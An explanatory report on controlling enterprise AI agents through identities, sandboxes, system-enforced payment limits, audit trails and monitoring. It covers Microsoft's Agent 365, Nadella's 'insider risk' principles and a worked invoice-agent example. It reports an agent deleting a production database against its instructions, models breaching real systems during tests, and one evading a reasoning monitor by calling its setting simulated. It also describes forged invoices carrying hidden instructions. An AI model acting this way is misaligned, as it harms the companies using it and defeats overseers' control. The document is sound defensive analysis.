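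A sandbox would have stopped the deletion if it had kept the agent away from the unrelated file or from Railway's production systems. A policy's effect would have depended on what enforced it. PocketOS had written safety rules into the agent's instructions, but the agent deleted the volume anyway. A rule in Railway's software would have been more effective. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but commands sent directly by programs took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands. The records that Nadella wanted would have helped Crane find out what had happened, but only after the data was gone.

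The most direct protection would have been a token limited to changing domains. Nadella doesn't mention narrow permissions in his quoted remarks, though "policies" could include them. A company that applied his advice only to its agents could still miss the danger, because the token didn't belong to the agent. The company has to limit every credential an agent might find, including those its employees made for themselves and forgot.

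### Is this too much work?

Administrators have a reasonable objection that issuing such narrow tokens takes too much work. If the invoice agent got a separate token for each of 400 invoices a month, and each token covered three folders, someone would have to decide on 1,200 folder permissions a month for one agent. Nobody will do that by hand, and people in a hurry will grant broad access instead. The PocketOS case supports the objection, because Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create a token at Railway gave it broader access than the job required.

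Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, agree that companies cannot list every action an agent might take. They propose reusing the rules that already govern people. The document store already records which folders the manager can open, so their system starts from her access and narrows it to what she has delegated and to the part of the company where the agent is working. Nobody has to write a separate rule for each folder, and if the manager changes jobs, the agent's access changes with hers. They prove that adding these rules doesn't change people's existing permissions, and they measure how much the extra checks slow a system down. The tests used large artificial sets of rules, so they don't show how much work the method would save a real IT department. The method would also carry over mistakes in the company's existing permissions. If six of the manager's 40 folders are left over from her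 previous job, she could still delegate access to them.

Other researchers have software work out what the task needs. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, which selects permissions to cover an agent's proposed plan, and Conseca, which derives rules from information the company has marked as trusted. Janus applies a person's standing rules first and consults her only about requests the rules don't settle. Zhou and Zhang also suggest reusing an approval as long as its conditions hold. The manager could then approve "check this batch" once, and the agent would ask again only before doing anything beyond that.

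These methods replace much of the clerical work with a calculation that can be wrong. Zhou and Zhang note that the choice of scope may depend on a model, and a model might request eight folders when three would do. Cryptography can stop a helper from widening that scope, but it cannot correct a scope that was wrong from the start. The IT department therefore has good reason to keep setting the agent's overall clearance itself. If it limits the agent to 12 folders, a bad calculation could expose 12 at most, and reviewing that list from time to time is manageable.

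## Sandboxes, policies and audit trails

An agent's identity and permissions protect only the systems that check them. The other controls in Nadella's proposal apply elsewhere: sandboxes limit what an agent can reach, policies set conditions on what it does there, and audit trails let people see afterwards what it did.

### Sandboxes

Programs normally ask the operating system to open files and network connections. In a sandbox, the operating system checks each request against a list of what is allowed and refuses the rest. The same list applies to any program the agent writes and runs there.

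For the invoice agent, the list might contain one working folder and connections to the mailbox, the purchasing system, the supplier list, the document store and the payment queue. If the agent writes a small program to convert a supplier's file, that program can work in the folder, but it can't download a converter from the internet or search the finance manager's other documents. The company can also leave tools such as a web browser out of the sandbox. Unlike an identity, a sandbox could have helped at PocketOS by keeping the agent from opening the file that contained the token.

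Microsoft sells a sandbox of this kind, Microsoft Execution Containers, which became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026). CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) relays Microsoft's description of how it works: a developer declares which files, network connections, processes and parts of the screen a program may use, and the software enforces those limits while the program runs. Riley (2026) writes in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* that the monitoring sits outside the container, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't use it to switch the monitoring off. A company can also give an agent its own computer. Windows 365 for Agents, which Microsoft began previewing in the United States in May 2026, supplies these computers from a data centre.

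A company can in principle enclose everything an AI agent does, because the agent can act only through the tools and connections that software gives it. Companies have no close equivalent for their staff, and could not run an office if they confined people that way. An employer can lock a filing cabinet or restrict a clerk's laptop, but the clerk still has her own phone, remembers what she has read and goes home in the evening.

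Data could leak through any connection the company permits. A sandbox can stop a deceived agent from uploading contracts to an unapproved website, but perhaps not from emailing them, because the agent needs email to do its job.

The list is also hard to draw up. If it is too short, the agent's work fails, and someone in a hurry will probably add too much to it. Windows has a learning mode that records what an agent uses before the company blocks anything, and Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, recommends starting there: "Audit first, block later." But the agent is unrestricted while it is being observed, and two weeks of observation in March won't show what it needs when the company closes its books in December.

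The worst failure is a sandbox that everyone wrongly believes is closed. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, and Anthropic had reported in July that neither it nor the partner running them had known. A company should therefore test its sandbox from the inside, for example by trying to load an outside web page, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the settings.

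### Policies and prompts

A policy here means a rule that a system enforces. Companies also write rules into an agent's prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, but these can work quite differently from a policy even when the wording is identical.

So far the finance manager has approved every payment. Suppose the company now lets the agent release routine payments itself but wants her approval for anything above €1,000. It could write in the prompt, "Never release a payment above €1,000 without approval." The model would read that sentence along with the text of each invoice, but it could still release a larger payment without approval. A German supplier might write twelve thousand five hundred euros as "12.500", which the model could read as twelve and a half. A forged invoice might contain hidden text stating that the manager has already approved it. Or the model might fail to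 apply the rule, as the agent at PocketOS did with the safety rules in its instructions.

If the company puts the rule in the payment system instead, it works like this:

1. The agent requests a payment of €12,500 to a supplier.
2. The payment system compares the amount with the limit and holds the payment.
3. The manager sees the amount and the bank account, along with the account number in the supplier list.
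4. If she approves, the system pays exactly that amount to exactly that account. If the agent changes either, it has to ask again.

The model's reading of the rule no longer matters. If it misreads "12.500" and requests a payment of €12.50, the system lets the payment through, but the company only underpays a supplier. The details in the third step should come from the payment system and the supplier list, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the forger's story to the one person who is supposed to catch the forgery.

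Nadella made the general argument in an essay on 10 October 2026. Riley reports that he urged companies to keep safeguards outside the model and wrote that the most trustworthy system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least." Prompts are a poor place for rules that would cost the company a lot of money if the agent broke them, but they are still useful for instructions that software can't easily check, such as asking for clarification when a description of work is vague or writing politely to suppliers.

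A policy adds conditions that an identity and a list of permissions usually leave out. For example, an agent's permissions may allow it to release payments, while the policy restricts those payments based on the amount, the supplier and what the agent has already paid that day.

Enforced rules typically fail because the system applies them literally. A thief who learns of the €1,000 limit can send invoices for €950. The company can add a second limit on the total paid to each supplier in a week, and a third on payments to any supplier added in the past month, but each rule only covers a trick that somebody has thought of. The company also has to make sure there is no other route to the bank, such as an older payment program without the limit.

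Setting the limit very low doesn't solve the problem. At €50, the manager might have to approve 380 of the 400 invoices a month, and she would soon click "approve" without reading them. With 40 to approve, she has time to compare each with the order. The right limit depends on how much the company can afford to lose on payments she doesn't see.

### What an audit trail has to record

An audit trail is a record of an agent's actions from which a person can later reconstruct what happened and on whose authority. Suppose the invoice agent emails a supplier's price list to a stranger. Each record needs at least four things:

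| What the record must show | Example | What the company can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The Leeds invoice agent | Which agent to stop |
| The person it acted for | The finance manager | Whose authority it used |
| The action | Sent an email with an attachment | Whether anything left the company |
| The data touched | One supplier's price list | What leaked and whom to warn |

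In an audit trail, an agent's identity shows only which agent acted. Many logs are weakest at recording the content the agent handled. For example, a mail server may record that a message had an attachment but not which contract it contained.

The systems that carry out an agent's requests should write the log, because the agent's own account of its work can leave things out or get them wrong. The agent should not be able to edit the log. The log should also include refused requests. If the invoice agent tries to open the payroll 12 times and is refused each time, it has done no damage, but somebody should find out why it tried.

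Even a complete audit trail doesn't prevent anything by itself, and people may never look at it. It can show that the agent opened a forged invoice at 10:11 and sent the price list at 10:12, which suggests but doesn't prove that the invoice caused the leak.

### Reading 20,000 records a day

The finance manager's 400 invoices a month come to about 20 per working day. If the agent takes ten logged actions on each, it produces 200 records a day. At 30 seconds per record, she would need an hour and 40 minutes to read them, time she could spend checking some of the invoices herself.

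If the company had 100 such agents, the number Nadella says he often runs at once, they would produce 20,000 records a day. Reading a day's records would take about 167 hours, which is full-time work for 21 people, and nearly all of the records would be harmless.

Software has to read most of the records. It can pick out every payment to a new bank account, every refused request and every action outside an agent's usual pattern. For some purposes it is better than a person. Someone reading one record at a time might not notice that an agent had looked up 300 suppliers in an hour, since each lookup is ordinary, but a program that counts lookups would flag it at once.

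Filters also miss some harmful records and flag some harmless ones. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 records show something harmful. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would pass on about 218 records, 18 of them harmful. A person could read those in under two hours, instead of 167 hours for the full set, but two harmful records would remain among the 19,782 that nobody reads. The company could make the filter more sensitive, but it would then flag more harmless records.

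Anthropic had to do this on a far larger scale when it looked for further incidents like those in its security tests. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review those. People would have needed about 77,000 hours to review them at 30 seconds each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. An earlier, quicker search had left out a whole set of relevant transcripts, including the one that contained the fourth incident.

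A model that reviews another model's work can also be misled by what that model writes. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed one of the incidents, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor therefore treated its actions as harmless. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. A model reviewing the invoice agent should at least see the payment and the supplier list, and not rely on the agent's explanation of why the payment was fine.

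People can check the filter by reading a random sample of the records it lets through. Reading a hundred takes 50 minutes. If all of them are harmless, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the unflagged records are harmful. But 3% of nearly 20,000 is almost 600 a day, so the company can use a small sample to catch a filter that misses a lot, but will learn very little from it about rare disasters. It is safer to hold actions that could cause such a disaster until someone approves them than to hope someone finds them in the log.

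### What Agent 365 did at launch

Microsoft sells many of these controls as Agent 365, which it first presented at its Ignite conference in November 2025 and released on 1 May 2026. Miller's analyst report *Agent 365* (2025, updated June 2026) describes the product as a set of features drawn from Entra, Purview, Defender (Microsoft's security software) and other services. One part of the product may therefore be finished while another is still on trial.

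Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) explains that Microsoft calls a feature "generally available" when it is finished and "preview" when Microsoft may still change it, and that the "Frontier program" gives early access to customers who opt in. A private preview is open only to selected customers. Frontier's preview features lack the service guarantees that companies expect for everyday operations, according to itelio's *Microsoft Agent 365 becomes generally available (GA)*.

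The product centres on a registry that lists a company's agents. Microsoft says it also provides reports on agents' activity and performance, and risk signals from Defender, Entra and Purview. At launch, Microsoft released these functions for agents that act on a user's behalf and agents that work in the background with their own access, while support for agents that take part in a team's work was in preview (Microsoft, 2026). It also released network controls that can restrict some agents, including those on employees' computers, to approved web destinations.

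A registry is of little use if it lists only the agents that the IT department knows about, and employees install agents themselves. At launch, Microsoft's tools could detect only one kind of agent on Windows computers, OpenClaw, and only for Frontier customers. By October they could detect 60 kinds.

In Purview, a company can label supplier contracts "confidential", for example, and set rules about where confidential files may go. Microsoft has announced the general release of features that monitor how agents behave and apply insider-risk policies to them, much as Purview already does for staff. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access causes harm by mistake, out of malice or because they have been compromised.

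### What Microsoft added in October and November

On 19 October 2026 Microsoft announced controls that tighten as an agent's behaviour becomes more suspicious. Dynamic Agent Risk gives each agent a score that rises when it departs from what its user or the company intended. Dynamic Conditional Access then restricts the agent. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) lists possible responses, including removing the agent's ability to change anything, narrowing the data and networks it can reach, and requiring human approval for major actions. At the highest risk, the system can isolate or stop the agent.

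If the invoice agent suddenly began looking up hundreds of suppliers, the system might revoke its write access but not its read access. The agent then couldn't queue a payment to a thief, but it could keep collecting account numbers, so the company would want to restrict what it can read as well. The score could also be wrong, since an agent that is working properly may look up hundreds of suppliers during an annual review.

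At Ignite, which opened on 17 November, Microsoft moved the risk score into preview. *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) also announced that agents built on other companies' platforms, such as Salesforce's and Google's, would get identities in Entra. On supported platforms, administrators can see what an agent was asked to do, what it did, which tools, models or other agents it called and whether it succeeded. That description doesn't mention the person the agent acted for or the files it opened, so a company should check whether the records include them.

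Burgerhout reports that Defender's protection for agents on Windows computers, which can log or block harmful actions, is generally available to customers with the right licence. According to *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Hoitingh, 2026), most of Purview's new functions from Ignite will enter public preview only in January 2027, including rules to stop agents on employees' computers from sending out sensitive data. Purview won't scan files that employees upload or link to in prompts to Microsoft's Copilot assistant until the relevant preview arrives.

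| Function | What it does | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent registry and activity reports | List agents and show what they do | Released |
| Network controls | Restrict agents to approved web destinations | Released |
| Purview monitoring and insider-risk policies | Look for risky behaviour with company data | Released |
| Execution Containers | Confine agents on Windows 11 | Released, with some controls in preview |
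| Defender runtime protection | Logs or blocks harmful actions on Windows | Released |
| Entra identities for agents on other platforms | Bring outside agents under the same access rules | Preview |
| Dynamic Agent Risk | Scores each agent continuously | Preview |
| Dynamic Conditional Access | Restricts an agent as its score rises | Private preview in October |
| Dynamic Permissions | Grants access for one task and then ends it | Private preview in October |
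| Purview data rules for local agents | Stop sensitive data leaving through an agent | Announced |

The finance manager's company could use the released functions to register the invoice agent, confine it and monitor its handling of contracts. None of the functions in the table sets the €1,000 limit on payments, so the company would still have to build that rule into its payment system, where the software can identify payments.

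## How far the comparison with employees holds

The comparison with employees depends on an argument that Nadella did not spell out in the published quotations from June:

1. Companies already manage capable people whose behaviour they cannot fully predict.
2. They do so with identities, limited access, records and supervision.
3. AI agents resemble these people in the respects that matter.
4. Companies should therefore use the same methods for agents.

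Nadella came close to making the argument himself in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay he posted on X on 10 October 2026. He wrote that companies have "learned a lot about how to handle powerful actors inside the enterprise", and gave the examples of establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and creating containment boundaries.

Companies hire people they can't fully predict. A finance manager cannot know whether a new clerk will misread an amount or take a bribe, but she has to hire someone. Companies limit the risk with identities, access limits, records and supervision. But clerks also have salaries, reputations and consciences, and they know that a thief may go to prison. Because a company relies on all of these at once, its low losses don't show how well the first four would work alone.

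Most differences between agents and people are irrelevant here because no control depends on them. For example, a password works even if its user has no body. Wanting to keep a job does matter, because the threat of dismissal works only on someone who wants to.

### One hundred identical twins

Suppose a staffing agency offers the finance manager 100 identical workers. They work fast, cost little and rarely make mistakes with figures, but they believe any plausible letter they open.

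An employer could give each AI agent a login, access to a few folders and a supervisor, as it would a human employee. The logins would show which agent had made a payment, and the access limits would keep all of them out of the payroll. But if the agents were copies of the same model, a thief who wrote one letter that deceived an agent could send it to 100 of them and get 100 payments. An agent checking another's work would probably accept the letter too.

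She might still hire them. After interviewing one, she would know a lot about the other 99, and she would at least know their weakness. But she would have to organise the office around it, for example by having someone from outside the family confirm every new bank account.

The twins are easier to fool than a good AI model, which refuses many fraudulent requests and doesn't always respond to the same letter in the same way. But they are easier to manage than agents in other ways, because they work at human speed, can't be copied overnight, and can be deterred by the threat of prison.

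### Copies

A company that wants 100 more clerks has to find the money, advertise and interview, so senior people know about it. But an employee can copy an agent in seconds without telling anyone, so the usual hiring checks, such as budget approval, references and a probation period, don't happen unless the company adds them. Individual identities and expiry dates carry over well from staff to agents, but individual supervision does not. At Nadella's ratio of a thousand agents to each employee, a manager who spent one minute a day on each agent would need almost 17 hours.

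The online essay *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* argues that AI systems working inside a company could combine the worst of both threats, because they could have an insider's access and also outnumber the people guarding against them. Human insiders need broad access to do their jobs, but most of their colleagues are honest and can keep an eye on them. Outside attackers may outnumber the company's defenders, but they start with no access.

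The same essay acknowledges that defenders have advantages too, and copying provides one of them. The IT department can take a copy of the invoice agent and run it on 10,000 old invoices over a weekend, with 500 forgeries mixed in. No clerk would agree to a test that long. If the copy pays a forger, the department can change the instructions, repeat the test and update every agent at once, whereas it would have to train 100 clerks one by one. But the test covers only the tricks somebody thought to include, and the results apply to the agents in use only if they have the same model, instructions and tools as the copy.

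The company can also make adding an agent somewhat more like hiring an employee by requiring a budget code and a sponsor's approval for each new agent identity. Someone then has to justify each additional agent, as they would a new hire.

### Speed

Much supervision of staff works because people are slow. A clerk who has misunderstood the rules and takes three minutes per payment can make ten bad payments while her manager is in a half-hour meeting. If each payment is limited to €1,000, the most the agent in the earlier example may pay without approval, the company would lose at most €10,000. An agent that releases ten payments a minute could make 300 in the same time, and the company could lose up to €300,000.

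Reviewing work at the end of the day is a much weaker control on an agent than on a clerk, because an agent can take many more actions before the review. Rules that a system applies before each action remain effective because they work at the speed of the software. For example, a payment system will hold the three-hundredth payment above the limit just as it held the first.

The company can also limit how fast the agent pays. If the payment system accepted no more than 20 payments an hour from the agent, the possible loss during the meeting would fall to €20,000. The company receives only about 20 invoices per working day, so the cap would hardly ever delay legitimate payments. Few employers would ask a clerk to work at a fraction of her speed so that someone could watch, but making an agent wait does it no harm.

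A cap does less when a single action can do all the damage. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database with one command, and no limit on commands per hour would have helped. The company has to identify such actions in advance and delay them or require approval.

### Convincing letters

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), Rescorla describes how attackers can construct inputs that make an AI system produce results of their choosing. The forged invoice with hidden instructions is an example of such an input.

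A defender of the comparison can reply that thieves fooled clerks with forged invoices long before AI. That is why many companies don't let a clerk change a supplier's bank details based on a letter alone. The clerk must first phone the supplier, using the number already on file. This procedure also works well for agents, because it doesn't depend on whether the reader of the letter is gullible. An agent can prepare the change, and someone else can phone the supplier.

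The comparison holds less well for training. A company can teach its clerks to recognise fraud, and a clerk knows that a supplier's letter is not an order from her manager, however official it sounds. A model receives both the manager's instructions and the supplier's letter as text. Developers train models to distinguish the instructions they should obey from other text, but this training can fail.

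The thief can also rehearse his attack on an agent. With a clerk, he gets one or two attempts before she becomes suspicious. But if he knows or guesses which model the invoice agent uses, he may be able to rent the same model, try 1,000 versions of his invoice in private, and send only the one that worked. That version may still fail in the real attack, because he doesn't know the agent's exact instructions or the payment system's rules. Keeping those details confidential therefore helps, but it would be unwise to rely on their staying secret.

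A clerk may also have second thoughts after work and phone the bank because the new account number looked odd. An agent that has finished its task doesn't return to it unless somebody has arranged a later check.

### Many agents, one model

Companies often have one clerk prepare a payment and another approve it. This works well if the two tend to make different mistakes, but two agents built on the same model may make the same ones.

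Suppose a company has 100 subsidiaries, each with its own invoice agent, and a thief sends every agent the same forged invoice for €1,000. Each agent has a 5% chance of paying. On average, five agents will pay, for a loss of €5,000, whether or not they share a model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that more than 12 pay is less than 1 in 500. If they behave identically, there is a 95% chance that none pays and a 5% chance that all 100 do, which would cost €100,000.

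Real agents probably fall between these extremes. Statisticians measure how closely such mistakes go together with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for identical ones. If n agents each have a probability p of paying, and ρ is the same for every pair, the standard deviation of the number that pay, a measure of how far the result typically is from the average, is

√( n · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ) ).

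The chance that an agent and a second agent checking its work both accept the same forgery is

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p).

With 100 agents and a 5% chance of error, the results are:

| Correlation between mistakes (ρ) | Average number of agents that pay | Standard deviation | Chance that agent and checker both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15.5 | 2.6% |
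| 1 | 5 | 21.8 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.5, adding a checker roughly halves the risk, whereas adding an independent one would reduce it to a twentieth. A company that counts its checkers without considering how similar they are can therefore greatly overestimate its safety.

A company can check the agent's work with a model from a different supplier, but the two models may share weaknesses, since developers use similar methods and much of the same text to train them. The company can measure this overlap by giving both models the same forged test invoices and counting how many both accept. An ordinary program is better for comparing account numbers, because persuasive text has no effect on it.

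Employees can fail together too. If the company's training manual has the wrong rule for German decimal points, every clerk who follows it will make the same mistake. But clerks differ in experience and temperament, and one of them will probably ask about the rule eventually. A company that wants similar variety among its agents has to plan and pay for it.

### Dismissal and prosecution

A clerk who steals €5,000 can expect to lose her job and perhaps her freedom if she is caught, while an agent has no salary to lose and cannot go to prison. Its developer may have trained it to avoid misconduct, and it may respond to a threat in its prompt, but a company cannot count on punishment to deter an agent as it can with most people.

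This also weakens controls that seem to have nothing to do with punishment. An audit trail discourages a clerk from stealing, even in weeks when nobody reads it, because she knows someone may. With an agent, the company should count on the trail only for what people or software find in it. A signed code of conduct also works partly because people who break it face consequences.

Even with human staff, however, deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and it doesn't help when a thief has tricked a clerk who thinks she is doing her job. These are also the most likely ways for the invoice agent to cause a loss. The agent has no debts, grudges or expensive habits, so it lacks some common reasons for stealing. Switching an agent off doesn't punish it, but does stop it from repeating the mistake. People who choose, approve and supply agents still have jobs and money to lose, so a company can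 direct its incentives at them.

The argument from employees therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one in its fourth step. Controls that set in advance what someone can do work for agents with little change, but those that rely on a person being slow, different from her colleagues, suspicious of strangers or afraid of the consequences need to be replaced.

### Models as insider risks

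Insider risk includes mistakes and compromised accounts as well as malice. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a paper about AI in government agencies, uses an American definition that covers anyone who might use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security. A clerk who emails the wrong file is an insider risk, and so is a clerk who sells files. Security staff manage this risk across the whole workforce, including people everyone likes and trusts.

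Two of the three causes apply to the invoice agent with little adjustment. It can misread an amount, and a forged invoice can make it act against the company. Malice is harder to apply to an agent. The closest equivalent is misalignment, in which a model's goals and behaviour depart from what its developers or the organisation using it intended. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that the resulting danger can be "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff, and that insider-risk programmes have not yet adapted to it. That is plausible for the damage, since a leaked contract is just as public whoever leaked it. But the same precautions may not work, because some depend on how people respond to being watched or punished.

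In the October essay, Nadella told companies to treat advanced models as insider risks, whether they are closed models, which the developer keeps under its control, or open-weight models, which anyone can download. He reasoned, without assuming malice, that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) was less careful in comparing the product to "a potential mole on the payroll", since a mole is a deliberate traitor.

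Nadella argued that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but can't trace a model's output to particular training data or parameters. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He concluded that a company remains responsible for those actions whatever the model's supplier has promised, and that the company must separate "the supply of intelligence" from "the authority over it".

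In the invoice example, a supplier provides a model that can read an invoice and judge whether it matches the order, but the finance manager's company decides whether that judgement is enough to release money. Companies already distinguish between ability and authority for people. As Neely writes in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (2026), a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because "capability and delegation are different questions".

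Nadella wanted suppliers to let customers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. He called this non-negotiable and rejected "neuralese", reasoning in a form that people can't read, as an excuse for secrecy. But he also thought readable reasoning was not enough, because nobody yet knows how to make what a model writes reliably match what it does. He thought it was useful to have models check one another, but that a company relying on this alone can end up with what he called "nested black boxes", where one opaque model watches another.

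He therefore wanted the controls on access and actions to be outside the model. He traced this to a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Similarly, a clerk who requests payments should not be able to edit the list of people allowed to approve them.

### The seven principles

Nadella then set out seven principles for designing such systems. Most have a recognisable counterpart in the management of staff:

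| Principle | What Nadella asks for | Closest practice with staff |
|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | No important outcome depends on one model, and no model verifies its own work | A second person approves a payment |
| Observe everything | Every meaningful action leaves tamper-proof evidence that people can read | Accounting records, though not of everything a clerk does |
| Verifiability | Continuous tests of the whole system, including attacks, failures and unusual cases | Fire drills and fake phishing emails |
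| Independent controls | The organisation itself determines what a model can access and do | The employer, not the staffing agency, grants signing rights |
| Independent auditability | No single model controls both a system's behaviour and the evidence about it | Outside auditors |
| Containment | Companies assume that a model is compromised, and an authorized person can always stop it mid-task | Suspending an employee's account |
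| Incident disclosure | Prompt notice to those affected, and lessons shared across the industry | Notices to customers after a data breach |

Two of them, model diversity and continuous testing, address problems that the twins would cause. Model diversity helps protect against all the agents believing the same letter, though the calculation above shows that two models help much less than they seem to if they make similar mistakes. Continuous testing takes advantage of a company's ability to test a copy as often as it likes.

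Observing everything an agent does goes well beyond how employers normally treat employees. Few employers record every meaningful action a clerk takes, and many countries' privacy laws would restrict them if they tried. The invoice agent has no private life to protect, but its records may contain personal details about suppliers and staff. The volume of records is a harder problem than privacy.

The emergency brake attracted the most attention. Nadella wanted someone with the right authority to be able to halt a model at any moment, even halfway through a task. Disabling the invoice agent's identity may not stop it at once, because it may still hold an unexpired token. A reliable brake therefore also has to stop the agent's software or cut its connections.

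Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause errors. If the agent has paid a supplier but not yet marked the invoice as paid, it may pay again when someone restarts it. The payment system can prevent this by giving each invoice a unique reference and refusing a second payment with the same reference.

A brake also helps only if somebody uses it in time. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too short for anyone to read a warning, understand it and stop the agent. For damage that fast, the company has to rely on the other half of the principle, containing the model from the start. The brake is more useful against slow harm, such as when an agent spends an afternoon collecting suppliers' account numbers.

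Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, responded to the post, as Constantin reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026). In an earlier Bloomberg interview, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, Suleyman called containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites" for releasing superintelligent tools. He also said that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might "run away from us".

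Nadella, by contrast, set aside what he called "the hard problem of alignment", getting a model to pursue the goals people intend, and started with containment. This is sensible advice for the finance manager's company, because it can put a limit in its payment system but can't retrain the model. A company that develops models has less excuse for postponing alignment. Suleyman's condition therefore applies to Microsoft when it builds models, and Nadella's advice applies when it deploys them.

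### Did Nadella change his mind?

In June, headlines presented Nadella as welcoming agents as something like colleagues, and in October he told companies to assume that a model is compromised. That looks like a reversal, and recent events could explain one. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, presented the essay in the context of incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding months, including several hacks and an Anthropic model's false tip to the police in a homicide case. Nadella didn't name any incident in the essay.

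His recommendations changed much less than his tone. In June he had asked for identities, sandboxes, policies and agents that people could fully inspect and audit. The October essay includes all of these in some form. Between June and October, he also addressed human control in response to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reports that Nadella supported deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards, and wanted companies to control their own proprietary data.

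The essay is better understood as a more exact version of the June remark. It specifies that controls must be outside the model, a model must not produce the only evidence about its own conduct, and companies must disclose failures. It also removes an ambiguity in the comparison with employees. "Treat agents like employees" could mean trusting them, giving them names or including them in the team, whereas "Treat models as insider risks" applies only the way a company's security department handles employees.

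In one respect the proposal is stricter than anything companies do with staff. An employer knows that a clerk might be dishonest, but doesn't design the whole office on the assumption that she already is. Nadella asked for models to be treated as if they already were. This fits awkwardly with the autopilots he had introduced at Build, which have names and personalities, because people tend to be less wary of a colleague they like. A company can use both ideas if its payment system applies the same limits whatever the agent's personality.

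Nadella repeated the idea in November in Sydney, speaking with Commonwealth Bank chief executive Matt Comyn at the bank's Accelerate AI event. Neely, citing Capital Brief, quotes him as saying that companies should regard "some of these models" as an insider risk and put "very capable layers" around them. That is narrower than his essay, which included frontier models in general. By Neely's account, Nadella also argued that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee has. This comparison with employees is closer to the June headlines than any quotation in the original reports, but it is Neely's paraphrase and may not be Nadella's wording.

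Neely thought the timing was apt because, days earlier, Google's Threat Intelligence Group had described what he called the first known cyberattack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent read security patches, built working exploits and broke into a server without human direction. The attack makes the assumption of compromise more reasonable, since attackers who can automate their work can test many more companies, including their agents, for weaknesses. It doesn't show that a company's own agents are dangerous, because it came from outside.

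### Who should pay for the precautions?

The Business Index objected that Nadella's advice leaves buyers with the cost and the liability. Its summary of the article called Microsoft the world's biggest seller of workplace AI and suggested that building the emergency brake would probably not be Microsoft's job.

The complaint about cost is serious, although legal liability is a separate matter. To follow the seven principles, the finance manager's company would have to buy a second model, store tamper-proof records, test the whole system after every change and have someone available to stop the agent. A bank can afford this, but a company with 400 invoices a month might find that the precautions cost more than the clerk's work the agent was supposed to save. Customers would also duplicate much of the effort. If 10,000 of them each spend two days testing the same new model for the same well-known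 tricks, they use 20,000 working days on tests the supplier could have run once.

The best reply is that customers know things the supplier doesn't and should keep some decisions for themselves. Microsoft can't tell whether €1,000 is the right limit for this company, which of its suppliers are genuine or who may see its contracts. Customers also have good reason not to want a supplier to be the only judge of its own model. Similarly, when an employer takes on a clerk from a staffing agency, the agency checks her references but the employer decides whether she can sign cheques.

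This reply justifies leaving customers with the decisions, but not with all the work. The staffing agency, for example, checks references once so that each employer doesn't have to start from nothing. Similarly, a model's supplier can test the model against known attacks, publish the results and make the model's reasoning readable. A supplier of agents can build in a working brake and set cautious limits by default. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs, which protected customers who had never thought about the danger. Many of them would not have built that delay if it had been left to them.

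Nadella's principles put some of this burden on suppliers. For example, incident disclosures should include implementation details that change how agents behave at runtime, and often only the supplier has those. But he wrote mostly about what "we" must do, and Microsoft has more than one role in that "we". When it sells an agent built on another company's model, it is a customer of the model's developer and a supplier to the finance manager's company. The manager can reasonably ask Microsoft which of the seven principles its product already satisfies, which cost extra, and which her own staff must carry out.

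## What happens when managers are told an AI is a colleague

A company that gives its invoice agent an account must also decide how to present the agent to the people who work with it. It could name the agent "Invoice checker" and describe it as software that prepares payments. Or it could name it Ivy, give it a job title and put it under the finance manager on the organisational chart. The second approach is an example of AI-employee framing, which means presenting an agent to staff as a colleague or subordinate, with a name, a role or a place on the chart.

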